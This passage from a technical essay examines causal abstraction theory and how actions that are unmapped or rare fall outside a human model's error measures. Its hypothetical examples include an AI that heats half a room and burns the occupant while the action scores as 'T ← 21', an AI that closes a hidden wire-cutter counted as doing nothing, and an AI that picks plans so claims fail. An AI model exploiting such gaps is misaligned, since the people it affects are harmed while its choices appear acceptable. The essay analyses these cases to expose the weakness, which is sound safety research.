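A strong τ-abstraction must satisfy the commutation condition for every action that ω_τ maps, so neither the energy model nor the siren model qualifies. Beckers and Halpern repair both examples by using a plain τ-abstraction instead, with a list of allowed actions that omits the ones that violate the condition.

For the bucket, the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting velocity, height and mass all at once. The human model then makes correct predictions, but its only non-empty intervention sets both the kinetic energy K and the potential energy P. A person can no longer use the model to ask what happens if only K changes, because giving K a particular positive value requires setting the mass as well as the velocity, and the mass also affects P.

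The repair for the sirens is more surprising. It allows only interventions that include disabling the shared detector, which rules out doing nothing. The human model then correctly describes a building whose shared detector is already off. A different repair could allow doing nothing and remove the harmful action, but then the person could not silence just one siren, because this requires disabling the shared detector.

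Neither repair changes ω_τ, which still maps the removed actions. An AI that looked up counterparts without checking the list would still treat a full bucket as an untouched one.

### Bounded and unbounded variables

Whether ω_τ leaves an action undefined or maps it to doing nothing can depend on the range of values the modeller gives each variable. If masses run from 1 to 10 kg, speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second and heights from 0 to 10 metres, the largest possible energies are 500 joules kinetic and 981 joules potential. A 10 kg bucket can have any pair of energies up to these limits, but a lighter bucket cannot reach the highest energies. ω_τ therefore maps only the 10 kg setting to doing nothing and leaves any lower setting undefined.

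Ranges also matter in the averaging example of Rubenstein and colleagues, which Beckers and Halpern reuse. Variables X₁ to Xₙ influence variables Y₁ to Yₘ through linear equations, and the high-level model keeps only the two averages. Raising any X by one unit changes the sum of the Ys by the same amount, so it doesn't matter which X accounts for a change in the average.

Because the variables here can take any real value, Beckers and Halpern's definition of ω_τ maps an action that sets only some of the Xs to the empty intervention. They say instead that, apart from the empty intervention, ω_τ is defined here only for interventions that set all the Xs, all the Ys or both. Suppose there are ten Xs and someone sets X₁ to 20. The other nine can still bring the average to any value, so ω_τ maps the action to the empty intervention. The same is true of setting nine of the ten, because the tenth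 can still bring the average to any value. But if all ten would otherwise have been 20, setting nine of them to 1,000 raises the average from 20 to 902.

| Values each X can take | Averages still possible after X₁ ← 20 | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| any real number | any real number | empty intervention |
| 0 or more | 2 or more | none |
| 0 to 100 | 2 to 92 | none |

The middle row has an exception. If the Xs are people's incomes, which cannot be negative, setting one income to any positive amount is unmapped. But setting it to zero still allows every possible average, so ω_τ maps taking away someone's entire income to doing nothing.

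If the variables have bounded ranges wide enough for the values the equations produce, Beckers and Halpern's statement is correct, and so is their claim that the averaging example is a constructive abstraction. With unbounded ranges, the example is not even a strong abstraction, because it breaks the commutation condition for actions that set only some of the Xs. The argument that an unmapped action matches some human intervention in each context relied on a strong abstraction, so it doesn't apply in this case. A modeller who writes "any real number" for convenience probably doesn't expect this choice to affect which actions a safety rule catches.

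### A hidden wire-cutter

So far, every variable has affected the human description through τ. Left-out variables, which τ ignores, are a simpler case. Suppose the desk from the lamp example hides a wire-cutter that stays open unless someone closes it. The AI's model includes the cutter, but the human model has only the switch and the lamp.

If the AI closes the cutter, the lamp goes dark, but ω_τ maps the action to doing nothing, as it does with cutting the wire directly. If the probability that a hand has pushed the switch up is 0.9, closing the cutter has a value of 0.9 through actions and 0 through outcomes. If the AI raises the switch and closes the cutter together, ω_τ maps the combined action to "switch ← up", which has the highest possible value, 1, although the lamp stays dark.

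The same reasoning applies to any variable the human's model leaves out. ω_τ maps every setting of that variable to the empty intervention, whether the variable is the colour of the desk or the position of the cutter. Someone who knew about the cutter could choose "lamp ← dark" as its counterpart by hand, but the person whose values are at stake may not know the cutter exists.

We could restrict the definition to states that the low-level equations can produce. This would fix the cutter example, since closing the cutter always leaves the lamp dark, but not the bucket example, since a full bucket can have any pair of energies, depending on the context.

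*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) gives an example in which an important social variable is left out in the same way. Its low-level model of a cancer drug records whether each patient is wealthy, takes a first dose, takes a second dose and recovers. Wealthy patients are more likely to take the doses. The high-level model records only whether a patient takes both doses and whether they recover. Under the paper's equations, 34 percent of patients take both doses and 35.6 percent recover. Making every patient poor would lower these figures to 4 percent and 11.6 percent. ω_τ maps this intervention to nothing, although the high-level model passes the paper's consistency test for every query it covers, including counterfactual ones.

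Their test does not cover the intervention because they allow only low-level interventions on complete clusters, and wealth belongs to no cluster. In a footnote, they acknowledge that ω_τ is sometimes defined for other interventions, but they call such cases "contrived". They say that omitting them does not matter because complete clusters already provide a version of every high-level intervention. The omission is reasonable for their purpose of answering high-level questions with low-level data, but an AI that could change patients' wealth would be choosing from the omitted interventions.

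### Leaving out an intermediate cause

Beckers and Halpern's definition of a strong abstraction, read literally, excludes the cutter. The commutation condition must then hold both for doing nothing and for any action i that ω_τ maps to nothing, which gives

τ( M_L(c, i) ) = M_H( c′, empty intervention ) = τ( M_L(c, empty intervention) ).

So an action mapped to nothing must leave the high-level state as it would have been. This applies to every setting of a left-out variable, even when someone sets complete clusters at the same time, because adding a left-out variable to such an action does not change the high-level action it maps to. Left-out variables must therefore be inert, meaning they have no effect that τ records.

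Some left-out variables meet this requirement. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller can drop variables that don't affect any others. One example is the reading on a meter that only measures the lamp's current, since setting that reading by hand changes nothing else.

A temporary disturbance can also be harmless. Rubenstein and colleagues consider a system that settles into an equilibrium and a high-level model that records only the final values. Suppose a temperature at each step is half its previous value plus 10, so that it settles at 20. If someone raises it to 100 once, it falls to 60, 40, 30 and 25 and approaches 20 again. The final value is the same, so it is correct to map the disturbance to "nothing" in the high-level model.

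Intermediate causes, or mediators, usually fail the requirement. The human model leaves out the current, but stopping the current makes the lamp go dark even if the switch is up, so the current is not inert. Rubenstein and colleagues' theorem lets a modeller drop mediators that nobody intervenes on, but a strong abstraction has to allow stopping the current, because ω_τ is defined for that intervention.

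Beckers and Halpern nevertheless say that all of Rubenstein and colleagues' examples are constructive abstractions, and describe the variables outside the clusters as "marginalized away". If those examples include the theorem about mediators, either the claim is wrong about mediators or Beckers and Halpern intended a weaker requirement for the variables outside the clusters than their definition states.

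Later papers use weaker requirements. *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane, 2026) studies models with linear equations. Its version of strong abstraction requires only that each high-level intervention have at least one low-level intervention that produces the same result. One way to turn the lamp off is enough, and the cutter can remain active. This definition also avoids the problem with unbounded averages, because it places no requirement on actions that set only part of a cluster.

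| Definition | Can a left-out variable affect the high-level state? |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation (Rubenstein and colleagues) | Yes, if every allowed action on it has a counterpart that predicts the result |
| Plain τ-abstraction (Beckers and Halpern) | Yes, if the modeller keeps the actions that reveal the effect off the list |
| Strong or constructive τ-abstraction, read literally | No |
| Constructive abstraction as Xia and Bareinboim use it | Yes, because only actions on complete clusters are allowed |
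| Strong abstraction as Massidda and colleagues define it | Yes, because each high-level intervention needs only one low-level version |

In Massidda and colleagues' framework, active variables that the high-level model leaves out become part of its background. In the human model, the cutter would be like a burnt-out bulb, one of the unexplained conditions that can keep a lamp dark. This works while the cutter closes only by accident and the person's probabilities reflect how often that happens. If an AI closes it on purpose, those probabilities no longer apply.

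Massidda and colleagues study a different problem. When one left-out variable influences two high-level variables, the two can be correlated without either affecting the other, which makes it harder to estimate causal effects from data. They prove that, provided influences don't cancel out, the high-level model has no such hidden common causes exactly when no left-out variable influences two high-level variables without going through another variable that the abstraction uses. Their algorithm adds high-level variables until this condition holds. The condition doesn't require adding the cutter, which affects only the lamp.

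The reading of "strong" therefore determines what a claim of faithful abstraction implies about an AI's options. On the literal reading, an action that the map records as doing nothing cannot change a state that human values rank, so scoring it as doing nothing is correct. But even a model of a switch and a lamp fails this standard if the low-level model includes the current. On the weaker readings, many more human models qualify, but the claim guarantees nothing about actions on the variables they leave out.

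An AI could check each action that the map records as doing nothing by comparing the high-level state the action produces with the state that would have followed from doing nothing. This would catch the full bucket, the disabled detector and the closed cutter. But the check requires the AI to predict the action's outcome and translate it with τ. The AI can then apply the human utility function directly to the result, without needing the action's counterpart.

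## Heating half a room: what approximate abstraction leaves out of its error

Few useful human models would pass the exact definitions of abstraction. Boyle's gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas, yet people rely on it all the time. Beckers and colleagues hold that high-level models in science are generally only approximate abstractions, and they replace the pass-or-fail test with a score for how far a model's predictions can be from the truth.

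The score needs a distance d between high-level states, which the modeller chooses to suit the purpose. For each allowed intervention i and each context c, one follows both routes of the commutation condition and measures how far apart they end. The error is the largest gap:

error = max d( τ( M_L(c, i) ), M_H( c′, ω_τ(i) ) ).

The error is the largest gap over all allowed interventions and contexts, where c′ comes from the matching of contexts that makes this error smallest. An error of zero means the human model is an exact τ-abstraction. If contexts have probabilities, the gap for each intervention is averaged over contexts, and the error is the largest of these averages.

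A small worst-case error is useful for transferring values between models. Suppose the utilities of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. If the error is α, value through actions and value through outcomes differ by at most α for every action on the list, regardless of why the AI chooses it.

The score can also reveal an action that is mapped to nothing. Filling the bucket from 1 to 10 kg leaves the two routes 92.79 joules apart if d sums the differences in the two energies. A modeller who keeps this action on the list will see an error at least that large.

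The error score can't include unmapped actions. It measures the gap between two routes, and the second goes through ω_τ(i). If ω_τ(i) is undefined, there is only one route and no gap to measure, so the score's definition requires every listed action to have a counterpart.

### One room, two halves

Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70°F (about 21°C). In principle, someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, so that the mean kinetic energy matches that temperature, but nobody has this in mind when they adjust a thermostat.

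Let A and B be the temperatures of the two halves of a room, in whole degrees from −50 to 100°C. A person sits in the first half and is harmed if A is above 50. If nobody intervenes, both halves are at 18°C. The human model contains only the mean temperature T = (A + B)/2 and whether the person is harmed. In this model, harm occurs when T is above 50. The person's utility is 1 without harm and 0 with it.

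There are 143 ways to set both halves so that T is 21, and 42 of them put the first half above 50°C. One is (80, −38), which sets the first half to 80°C and the second to −38°C. ω_τ maps both (80, −38) and (21, 21) to "T ← 21".

Setting only the first half to 80 restricts the mean, T, without fixing it, since T could still be anything from 15 to 90, depending on the second half. The action is therefore unmapped, like forcing a single vote.

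| Action | Human counterpart | Predicted result | Actual result | Value through actions | Value through outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | empty intervention | 18, no harm | 18, no harm | 1 | 1 |
| Set both halves to 21 | T ← 21 | 21, no harm | 21, no harm | 1 | 1 |
| Set the halves to 80 and −38 | T ← 21 | 21, no harm | 21, harm | 1 | 0 |
| Set only the first half to 80 | none | undefined | 49, harm | undefined | 0 |

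Let the distance between two states be the difference in T, plus 1 if only one of them involves harm. Suppose the allowed interventions are doing nothing, the 151 settings that give both halves the same temperature, and (80, −38). The human model is right about all of these except (80, −38), where it misses the harm, so its error is 1.

If the modeller takes (80, −38) off the list, the error falls to 0 and the human model becomes an exact τ-abstraction, even though nothing about the room has changed. A constructive abstraction would not permit this, because its list must contain every mapped action. The modeller could also lower the error by choosing a different distance. Beckers and colleagues allow researchers to give a weight of zero to a variable they don't care about. If the modeller gave harm a weight of zero, the error would be 0 even with (80, −38) on the list.

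### Weighting actions by how likely they are

Deleting an awkward action is crude, so Beckers and colleagues also offer a way to keep it but give it little weight. They note that people often know something about how a high-level intervention is likely to be carried out. A heater with a fan, for example, will most likely spread the heat fairly evenly. An intervention distribution expresses this knowledge by giving, for each human intervention j, the probability P(i | j) that the low-level action i is the one that carries it out. This probability is positive for every listed action that ω_τ maps to j and zero for all others.

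The new score averages over these low-level actions and takes the worst case only over human interventions:

average error = max over j of Σ_i P(i | j) · E[ d( τ( M_L(c, i) ), M_H( c′, j ) ) ].

Suppose the fan produces (80, −38) once in every million times someone sets the room to 21°C, and produces (21, 21) otherwise. The average gap for "T ← 21" is then 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1, or one in a million. All the other human interventions have a gap of 0, so the error of the whole model is also one in a million.

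| How the modeller treats (80, −38) | Error |
|---|---|
| On the list, worst case counts | 1 |
| Off the list | 0 |
| On the list, with probability one in a million | 0.000001 |

The low figure depends entirely on the fan. If all 143 ways of reaching a mean of 21 were on the list and equally likely, the average gap for "T ← 21" would be 42/143, or about 0.29.

A researcher working under Eberhardt, who co-wrote *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, commented that the paper's most useful idea is the probability distribution over interventions. The commenter argues that an abstraction of temperature doesn't need to behave well when someone freezes half the room and burns the other half.

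### When an agent picks the rare setting on purpose

Suppose an AI controls the temperature of each half separately. Someone asks it to bring the room to 21°C, and the second half contains samples that keep best below −30°C. Value transfer through actions gives both (21, 21) and (80, −38) a score of 1, so the AI chooses between them based on the samples. It chooses (80, −38) and burns the person every time.

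The one-in-a-million figure was correct for the fan, but it doesn't describe the AI. If the AI chooses (80, −38) with probability q, the average gap for "T ← 21" is q. In general, replacing the modeller's distribution with the AI's can multiply the average gap by up to the largest ratio of the AI's probability to the modeller's for any single action, which here is a million. The worst-case error of 1 reflects this possibility, but averaging over the modeller's distribution hides it.

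The more recent score in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines the gaps between the human model's predictions and the translated results across environments and across low-level interventions, which have their own probability distribution q. When the total error is zero, the two match "q-almost surely", so here too the predictions can be wrong for interventions to which q assigns zero probability.

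The modeller might object that (80, −38) was never a real case of setting the room to 21°C. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) describes a modeller, Sofia, who accepts an action as the intended intervention only if the observations match her prediction, so no experiment can count against her model. The paper argues that standard causal formalisms provide no criterion for deciding whether a failed prediction refutes the model or shows that someone performed the wrong intervention. For the room, ω_τ provides one, and under it (80, −38) counts as "T ← 21". A modeller who excludes that action only after seeing the burn is, like Sofia, using the outcome to decide which interventions count.

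None of these calculations depends on what happens when the AI heats only the first half. Beckers and colleagues prove that when τ works cluster by cluster, one can always change the low-level equations so that the human model becomes an exact abstraction of the changed system. For the room, one such change makes harm depend on the mean temperature of the two halves. In this imaginary room, setting the first half to 80 brings the mean to 49 and leaves the person unharmed, whereas in the real room it burns them. The error doesn't reflect this difference because the theorem requires the human model to fit the imaginary room only on listed actions.

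### Total cholesterol and ambiguous manipulations

Beckers and colleagues, discussing the uneven room, cite an older analysis of the same difficulty, Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention ambiguous if setting a variable does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the outcome. Their hypothetical example is total cholesterol, which combines harmful LDL with protective HDL. Each type can be low or high, and total cholesterol is medium if exactly one is high.

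| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

In their population, HDL is high with probability 0.2 and LDL with probability 0.4, independently of each other. The overall rate of heart disease is therefore about 0.48. A treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium could lower that rate to 0.1 or raise it to 0.8, and someone who didn't know about the two types would not know which to expect.

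Spirtes and Scheines consider how to report the effect of such a treatment. One could give the whole range, put probabilities on the underlying values, or answer "can't tell". They regard it as misleading to report a single number without saying that it is one of several. A randomised trial gives this kind of misleading answer, because it measures the effect of one drug on total cholesterol, and its results don't show that another drug with the same effect on the total might do the opposite to the heart.

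An intervention can have a definite effect on one outcome and an ambiguous effect on another. In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, and is 0.3 whenever the total is medium. The intervention now has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease is ambiguous because the probability of that disease is 0.2 with low HDL and 0.9 with high HDL. So even a thorough check of a human model on one outcome doesn't show that the model is reliable for others. Similarly, setting the mean temperature of the room might have a predictable effect on a central thermometer and an unpredictable one on the person in the chair.

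### Translating a human action downward

Several authors try to give an ambiguous action a definite meaning at the low level. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to specify how interventions translate, because "set T to t" could refer to more than one physical procedure.

Xia and Bareinboim give a general rule for choosing randomly among low-level actions. Each action's probability is how often its values occur naturally among the cases that fit the high-level description, given the variables that influence them. In the cholesterol example, about 73 percent of people whose total is naturally medium have low HDL and high LDL, and the other 27 percent have high HDL and low LDL. "Set the total to medium" therefore means choosing between those two combinations with those probabilities. The predicted risk of heart disease is 0.73 × 0.8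 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.61.

Because the weights depend on circumstances, the rule can change the structure of the human model. In the insurance example, 80 percent of customers with a cheap plan at one company have the good cheap plan, compared with 20 percent at the other. "Choose a cheap plan" then leads to approval of 74 percent of claims at the first company and 26 percent at the second. The company affects approval only through the plan in the detailed model, but the coarse model also needs a direct effect of company on approval, because knowing the company helps predict which cheap plan the customer has.

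Xia and Bareinboim reject other rules. One is to use the plan that each customer would have had anyway, but this gives no answer for customers who would have bought the expensive plan. It also requires knowing what would have happened without the intervention, which an experimenter usually can't observe. Another is to use the lowest or highest probability compatible with the description. They consider this arbitrary and extreme, and doubt that a practitioner would mean it.

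They are probably right for an analyst, but the lowest value is the one that matters if an adversary chooses the plans. Suppose that approval under one cheap plan is independent of approval under the other. Then only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent of claims would succeed under both. An AI that knew each customer's circumstances could choose a plan under which the claim fails whenever one exists, which would bring the approval rate down to 9 percent, compared with 10 percent if everyone had the bad plan.

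In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) considers a more general version of the problem, where the high-level model may be irreducibly probabilistic. He says that translating downward would require two families of "inversion distributions". One gives the probability that a high-level value is realised by each of the low-level values compatible with it. The other does the same for interventions, which is harder because "set the room to 21" becomes a disjunctive intervention, "set the halves to (21, 21) or (20, 22) or (80, −38) or …", and one needs a theory of what it means to do one thing *or* another.

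The usual theory of causal models doesn't cover such actions. Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017) extends it with imaging, which shifts probability from possible worlds where a statement is false to nearby worlds where it is true. According to Beckers, Pearl concludes that any method that yields exact probabilities has to rely on ad hoc metaphysical assumptions. Beckers thinks the case with two models is significantly more complicated and leaves it open.

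He also gives a reason to doubt that a suitable τ always exists. People have never decided how concepts such as "inflation", "civil war" or "being grateful" relate to microscopic descriptions of the world, so there may be no stable map from the fine-grained states to these concepts. This is also a problem for value transfer through outcomes.

### Why unmapped actions still have no counterpart

All of these proposals start from a human action and assign probabilities to the low-level actions that could realise it. For "T ← 21", the candidates are the 143 settings of both halves. Setting only the first half to 80 is not a candidate for this or any other mean temperature. Xia and Bareinboim exclude it explicitly, because their low-level interventions must cover complete clusters.

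We cannot use Bayes' rule to invert an intervention distribution and infer which human action the AI was probably carrying out when it heated the first half of the room. The rule compares the probabilities of this low-level action under each human action. These are all zero, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

The human model's choice of variables can leave an action unmapped even when the model has lost no information. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, points out that whether an action counts as an intervention on a given variable depends on which other variables are in the model. Suppose a person tracks both the mean T and the difference D = A − B, and temperatures can be any real number. They can work out the temperature of each half from T and D, so their model has lost nothing. Heating the first half to 80 makes T + D/2 equal to 80 but fixes neither T nor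 D. Interventions in the human model can only fix T, D, both or neither, so the action remains unmapped, and a rule for filling in lost detail would not help.

The lottery that gave a forced vote its human value doesn't make value transfer through actions work here either. If the second half of the room is at 18°C, heating the first half to 80°C gives a mean of 49°C, so the natural stand-in for that action is "T ← 49". The human model predicts no harm at 49°C. Stand-ins gave correct predictions for the committee because its model was exact, but the model of the room is only approximate.

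### When it is safe to ignore rare cases

Beckers and colleagues have good reason to give rare cases little weight, since they see excluding such cases as a large part of an abstraction's purpose. People often take the ideal gas law, for example, to cover only gases in equilibrium. A definition that ruled out the law because it fails for contrived arrangements of molecules would also rule out almost everything people know about the world.

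This reply holds when the results don't affect which low-level action is selected. A fan, for example, is no more likely to produce a setting because it would burn people. The reply also holds when the rare setting is physically impossible, for example because the AI can only turn a dial connected to the fan. Taking (80, −38) off the list is then justified because the equipment can't produce it.

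Even with a fan, the stakes and the number of repetitions matter. If a system sets a million rooms to 21°C every day, a burn that has a one-in-a-million chance each time will happen about once a day. A modeller who counted harm as a million units of distance instead of one would get an average error of 1.

The reply fails when an agent searches the low-level actions and has a reason to prefer a rare one. The modeller could estimate the intervention distribution from the AI's past choices instead of from the fan. This would work until the AI's reasons changed, for instance on the day the samples arrived.

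The size of the error can depend on the available actions, and *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) concludes that the direction of causation between two averages can too. In its example, X₁ influences Y₁ and Y₂ influences X₂, but people talk only about the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys. Suppose each influence passes changes on in full. People who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ will find that the X average affects the Y average and not the other way round, while people who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ will find the opposite. A human model learned from human actions could therefore have the direction of causation backwards for an AI that can act on different variables.

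The error omits the action on only the first half of the room because that action has no counterpart in the human causal model. The error would omit it even if it happened every day. Freezing one half of a room while heating the other takes elaborate equipment, but a powerful heater beside the chair can overheat the first half without anyone controlling the second.

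## Editing a neural network: wider kinds of human-level intervention

Most current applications of causal abstraction are to neural networks, according to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside trained networks for algorithms that a person could follow. The low-level model is the network, with a variable for each neuron's activation (the number it outputs), and the high-level model is the algorithm. An action is an edit that overwrites some of the activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and change every low-level variable of a network precisely, which they can't do with weather or brains. In a small network, they can therefore work out exactly which edits the algorithm can represent.

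### A network that adds three digits

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a network that adds three digits x, y and z. Each digit is encoded as ten bits, with a single 1 marking which digit it is. The network has three hidden neurons. H₁ and H₃ both hold x + y, and H₂ holds z. The output O is H₁ + H₂. H₃ has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output.

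The human algorithm adds x and y to get a partial sum S₁, copies z into a variable w, and adds S₁ and w to get the total S₂. The state map τ reads S₁ from H₁, w from H₂ and S₂ from O, and ignores H₃. A neuron can hold any real number, but the algorithm's variables can only hold whole numbers: 0 to 18 for S₁, 0 to 9 for w and 0 to 27 for S₂.

Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, so the unedited network outputs 6.

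| Edit | Human counterpart | Output | Does τ cover the resulting state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ ← 9 | S₁ ← 9 | 12 | yes |
| H₁ ← 9.5 | none | 12.5 | no |
| H₁ ← 40 | none | 43 | no |
| H₁ ← 9.5 and H₂ ← 2.5 | none | 12 | no |
| H₃ ← 40 | nothing | 6 | yes |

Only 19 of the infinitely many values of H₁ have a counterpart. Similarly, only 10 of the 1,024 possible input patterns of ten zeros and ones stand for a digit.

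### States without a human description

Both papers by Geiger and colleagues allow the state map τ to be partial, dropping the usual requirement that it cover every low-level state. The 2025 paper uses a single extra symbol, meaning "no translation", for any state that τ doesn't cover.

This makes some unmapped actions harder to judge than forcing a single vote, which always led to a group total that a person could rank. Setting H₁ to 9.5 leads to a state with no human description, so the action's value is also undefined when judged by its outcomes. The argument that an unmapped action matches some human intervention in each context doesn't help, because it relies on τ to translate the resulting cluster.

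If we extended τ by rounding each activation to the nearest whole number, the human model would sometimes predict the wrong total. For example, when H₁ is 9.4 and H₂ is 2.4, rounding gives S₁ = 9 and w = 2, so the algorithm predicts 11. But the network outputs 11.8, which rounds to 12.

A smaller repair may be enough in cases like the fourth row of the table. The output there is 12, an ordinary total, and τ fails only because S₁ and w have no values. Since τ maps each cluster separately, the part that maps the output is still defined, and someone who cares only about the answer can use that part alone. In general, if a utility function depends on only a few high-level variables, τ needs to be defined only on the clusters that correspond to those variables.

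### Testing only the activations that inputs produce

Researchers don't know in advance what a pattern of activations in a trained network means. They often find out with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run of the network into another. For example, when the adding network runs on (4, 5, 6), H₁ is 9. Copying this value into H₁ during a run on (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 12, which matches the algorithm's output when S₁ comes from the first run and z from the second.

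This method also determines τ, which maps a pattern of activations to the value that the algorithm's variable has on the input that produced the pattern. τ is undefined for patterns that no input produces. Geiger and colleagues defined τ this way in 2021 for BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They state that these partial maps exclude some interventions on the network from the allowed set.

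A small example in the 2025 paper shows how short the list can be. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The human algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the network, each input shape corresponds to a cluster of two neurons, each pair check to a cluster of four, and the answer to a cluster of two. The second hidden layer belongs to no cluster. The intervention map covers only complete clusters, so no edit to a single activation has a counterpart in the human algorithm.

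With three possible shapes there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. The list has 81 interventions that only set the input, 81² = 6,561 that also paste in activations from one other run, and 81³ = 531,441 that paste them in from two. But across all these interventions, the four neurons that check a pair take only seven patterns. One is all zeros, which occurs when the shapes match, and the other six correspond to the six ordered pairs of different shapes. The algorithm passes every test on the list, but the tests don't show whether it would pass with any other pattern.

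Restricting the tests like this is reasonable if the aim is to explain how the network handles its normal inputs. It is less reassuring if an AI edits networks itself, because the AI could write any numbers into those four neurons.

### Replacing an equation

So far, human-level interventions have only fixed variables at constant values. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) also allows soft interventions at both levels. These replace a variable's equation with a new one that uses only causes that the old one used.

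Their best example is a circuit that adds two bits. The low-level model stores the sum in binary, with one variable for the twos digit and one for the ones digit. The human model has the two bits Y₁ and Y₂ and their sum Y₃. Suppose someone fixes the ones digit at 1. This sets only part of the cluster behind Y₃, so Y₃ can still be 1 or 3 and no constant matches the edit. But a changed equation does:

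Y₃ ← 2Y₁Y₂ + 1.

The circuit now rounds even sums up to the next odd number, so a sum of 0 becomes 1, a sum of 1 stays 1, and a sum of 2 becomes 3.

A low-level edit has a given soft intervention as its counterpart only if two conditions hold. First, the possible states must match under τ, as in Beckers and Halpern's definition, except that an intervened variable may take any value its new equation can produce. Second, the two models must agree on the results. Massidda and colleagues show that if one checks this agreement only for states that actually arise, the counterpart may not be unique.

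In their example, the low-level model multiplies two integers and the human model records only whether each number is even. The second integer is always even when the first is odd, so the two are never both odd. An edit replaces the product with the sum. One could describe the sum as "even only when both integers are even" or as "even only when both are even or both are odd". Both descriptions are right in every context. They give different answers only if someone also forces both integers to be odd, in which case the second is correct.

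The paper's stricter definition, soft abstraction, therefore requires agreement on every combination of values, including those that never arise. The counterpart is then unique. When each high-level variable has its own cluster, there is a formula for its new equation:

g(y, u) = τ_Y( F( τ⁻¹(y), τ_U⁻¹(u) ) ).

Here y and u are the human-level values of the other variables and the context. We pick any low-level state and context that translate to them, apply the edited low-level equations F to the cluster behind Y, and translate the result back with τ_Y. A counterpart exists only if every such choice gives the same result. The adding circuit passes this test, but forcing the third committee member's vote fails it if the human model doesn't record how each member would have voted.

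In the desk lamp example from the beginning, allowing soft interventions under the weaker definition gives reversing the wires a counterpart, "the lamp is lit when the switch is down". Cutting the wire still has none. "Lamp ← dark" fails the first condition because it allows only states in which the lamp is dark, while the states it is compared with include both lit and dark ones, since the wiring is a left-out variable. Doing nothing passes the first condition but gives the wrong prediction.

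The lamp model fails the stricter definition, which also covers combinations in which the switch is up but no current flows. In these cases, the filament is cold according to the low-level equation, but the lamp is lit according to the human equation. Requiring a unique counterpart therefore means that the human model can no longer leave out an intermediate cause such as the current.

### Transforming the old equation

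Geiger and colleagues (2025) define a broader kind of intervention called an interventional. A soft intervention supplies a new equation, whereas an interventional is a rule for turning the old equation into a new one. Suppose Y is true when X is above 5. "Y is true when X is at most 5" is a soft intervention, and "Y is the opposite of what it would have been" is an interventional. Both have the same effect the first time, but repeating the soft intervention changes nothing, while repeating the interventional restores the original equation.

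Interventionals can turn any causal model into any other with the same variables. Allowing all of them would make it too easy to find a counterpart, so Geiger and colleagues single out sets of interventionals that behave like hard interventions. In such a set, called an intervention algebra, interventions on different variables can be applied in any order, and the second of two interventions on the same variable overrides the first. Flipping a variable violates the second condition, because a second flip restores the original value instead of leaving the variable flipped.

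Fixing one digit of a number passes both tests. If the number would have been 347, setting its tens digit to 9 makes it 397. This acts like a hard intervention on a new variable, the tens digit. The edit to the adding circuit is the same kind of intervention, since it sets the last binary digit of the sum to 1. Many people would find that description easier to understand than 2Y₁Y₂ + 1.

Interventionals are mainly useful for networks in which a single neuron helps represent several concepts. In one of the paper's examples, a network outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. With inputs 0 and 1, the activations are about 0.34 and 0.94. Changing the hidden copy of the first input from 0 to 1 while leaving the second alone requires changing both activations together, to about 1.28 and 0.60.

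Geiger and colleagues prove that if one recodes a model's variables without losing information, every hard intervention on the new variables corresponds to an interventional on the old ones, and their construction gives exactly one for each. They also report that one can learn a rotation for a trained version of the shape-matching network that makes the simple algorithm an abstraction of the rotated network.

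Recoding changes which edits have counterparts, but some edits still have none. If someone moves only the first neuron to 1.28, both hidden copies of the inputs change, to about 0.88 and 1.32. The algorithm doesn't have these values, so the edit has no counterpart, just as heating half a room had none for a person who thought in terms of the mean and the difference.

### Two approaches from 2026

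Lorenz and Tull let an intervention give any set of variables new equations, which may depend on new causes, as long as no loops arise. In their most general definition, the modeller chooses the partial map ω, which only has to give correct predictions where it is defined. An intervention's counterpart therefore need not be unique. For constructive abstractions, they instead use a fixed rule, under which setting a complete cluster to s corresponds to setting its high-level variable to τ(s). This rule again leaves out edits to part of a cluster.

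Their version of the election example shows how much the general definition permits. The human model has a total for each group of 33 voters, but its background factors still include how each of the 33 would respond to the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote in favour can then correspond to giving the group total a new equation, "1 plus the votes of the other 32". This equation is correct in every context, but only because the supposedly coarse model keeps every voter's disposition in its background. A person who thinks only in totals could not state or apply it.

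*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* starts from the network and learns the high-level model from measurements. It assumes that low-level variables influence each other only through a smaller number of hidden factors, and that each factor is a fixed function of the low-level variables that feed into it. These factors become the high-level variables. The paper's parametric interventions are the same as interventionals.

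Under this assumption, one can construct a high-level counterpart for any hard intervention on the low-level variables. Suppose a factor W determines two neurons, a = W and b = W², and these determine a second factor Z = a + b. At the high level, Z = W + W². Setting a to 5 changes this equation to Z = 5 + W². If a neuron feeds into several factors, the edit changes the equation of each, so the construction also works for overlapping clusters, such as the pixels that belonged to both the upper and the left half of the grid.

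The construction also avoids the hidden wire-cutter. A neuron that feeds into no factor cannot influence anything else, so an edit to it correctly maps to nothing. But the counterpart may not be unique, because another equation for Z could differ only at values that W never takes.

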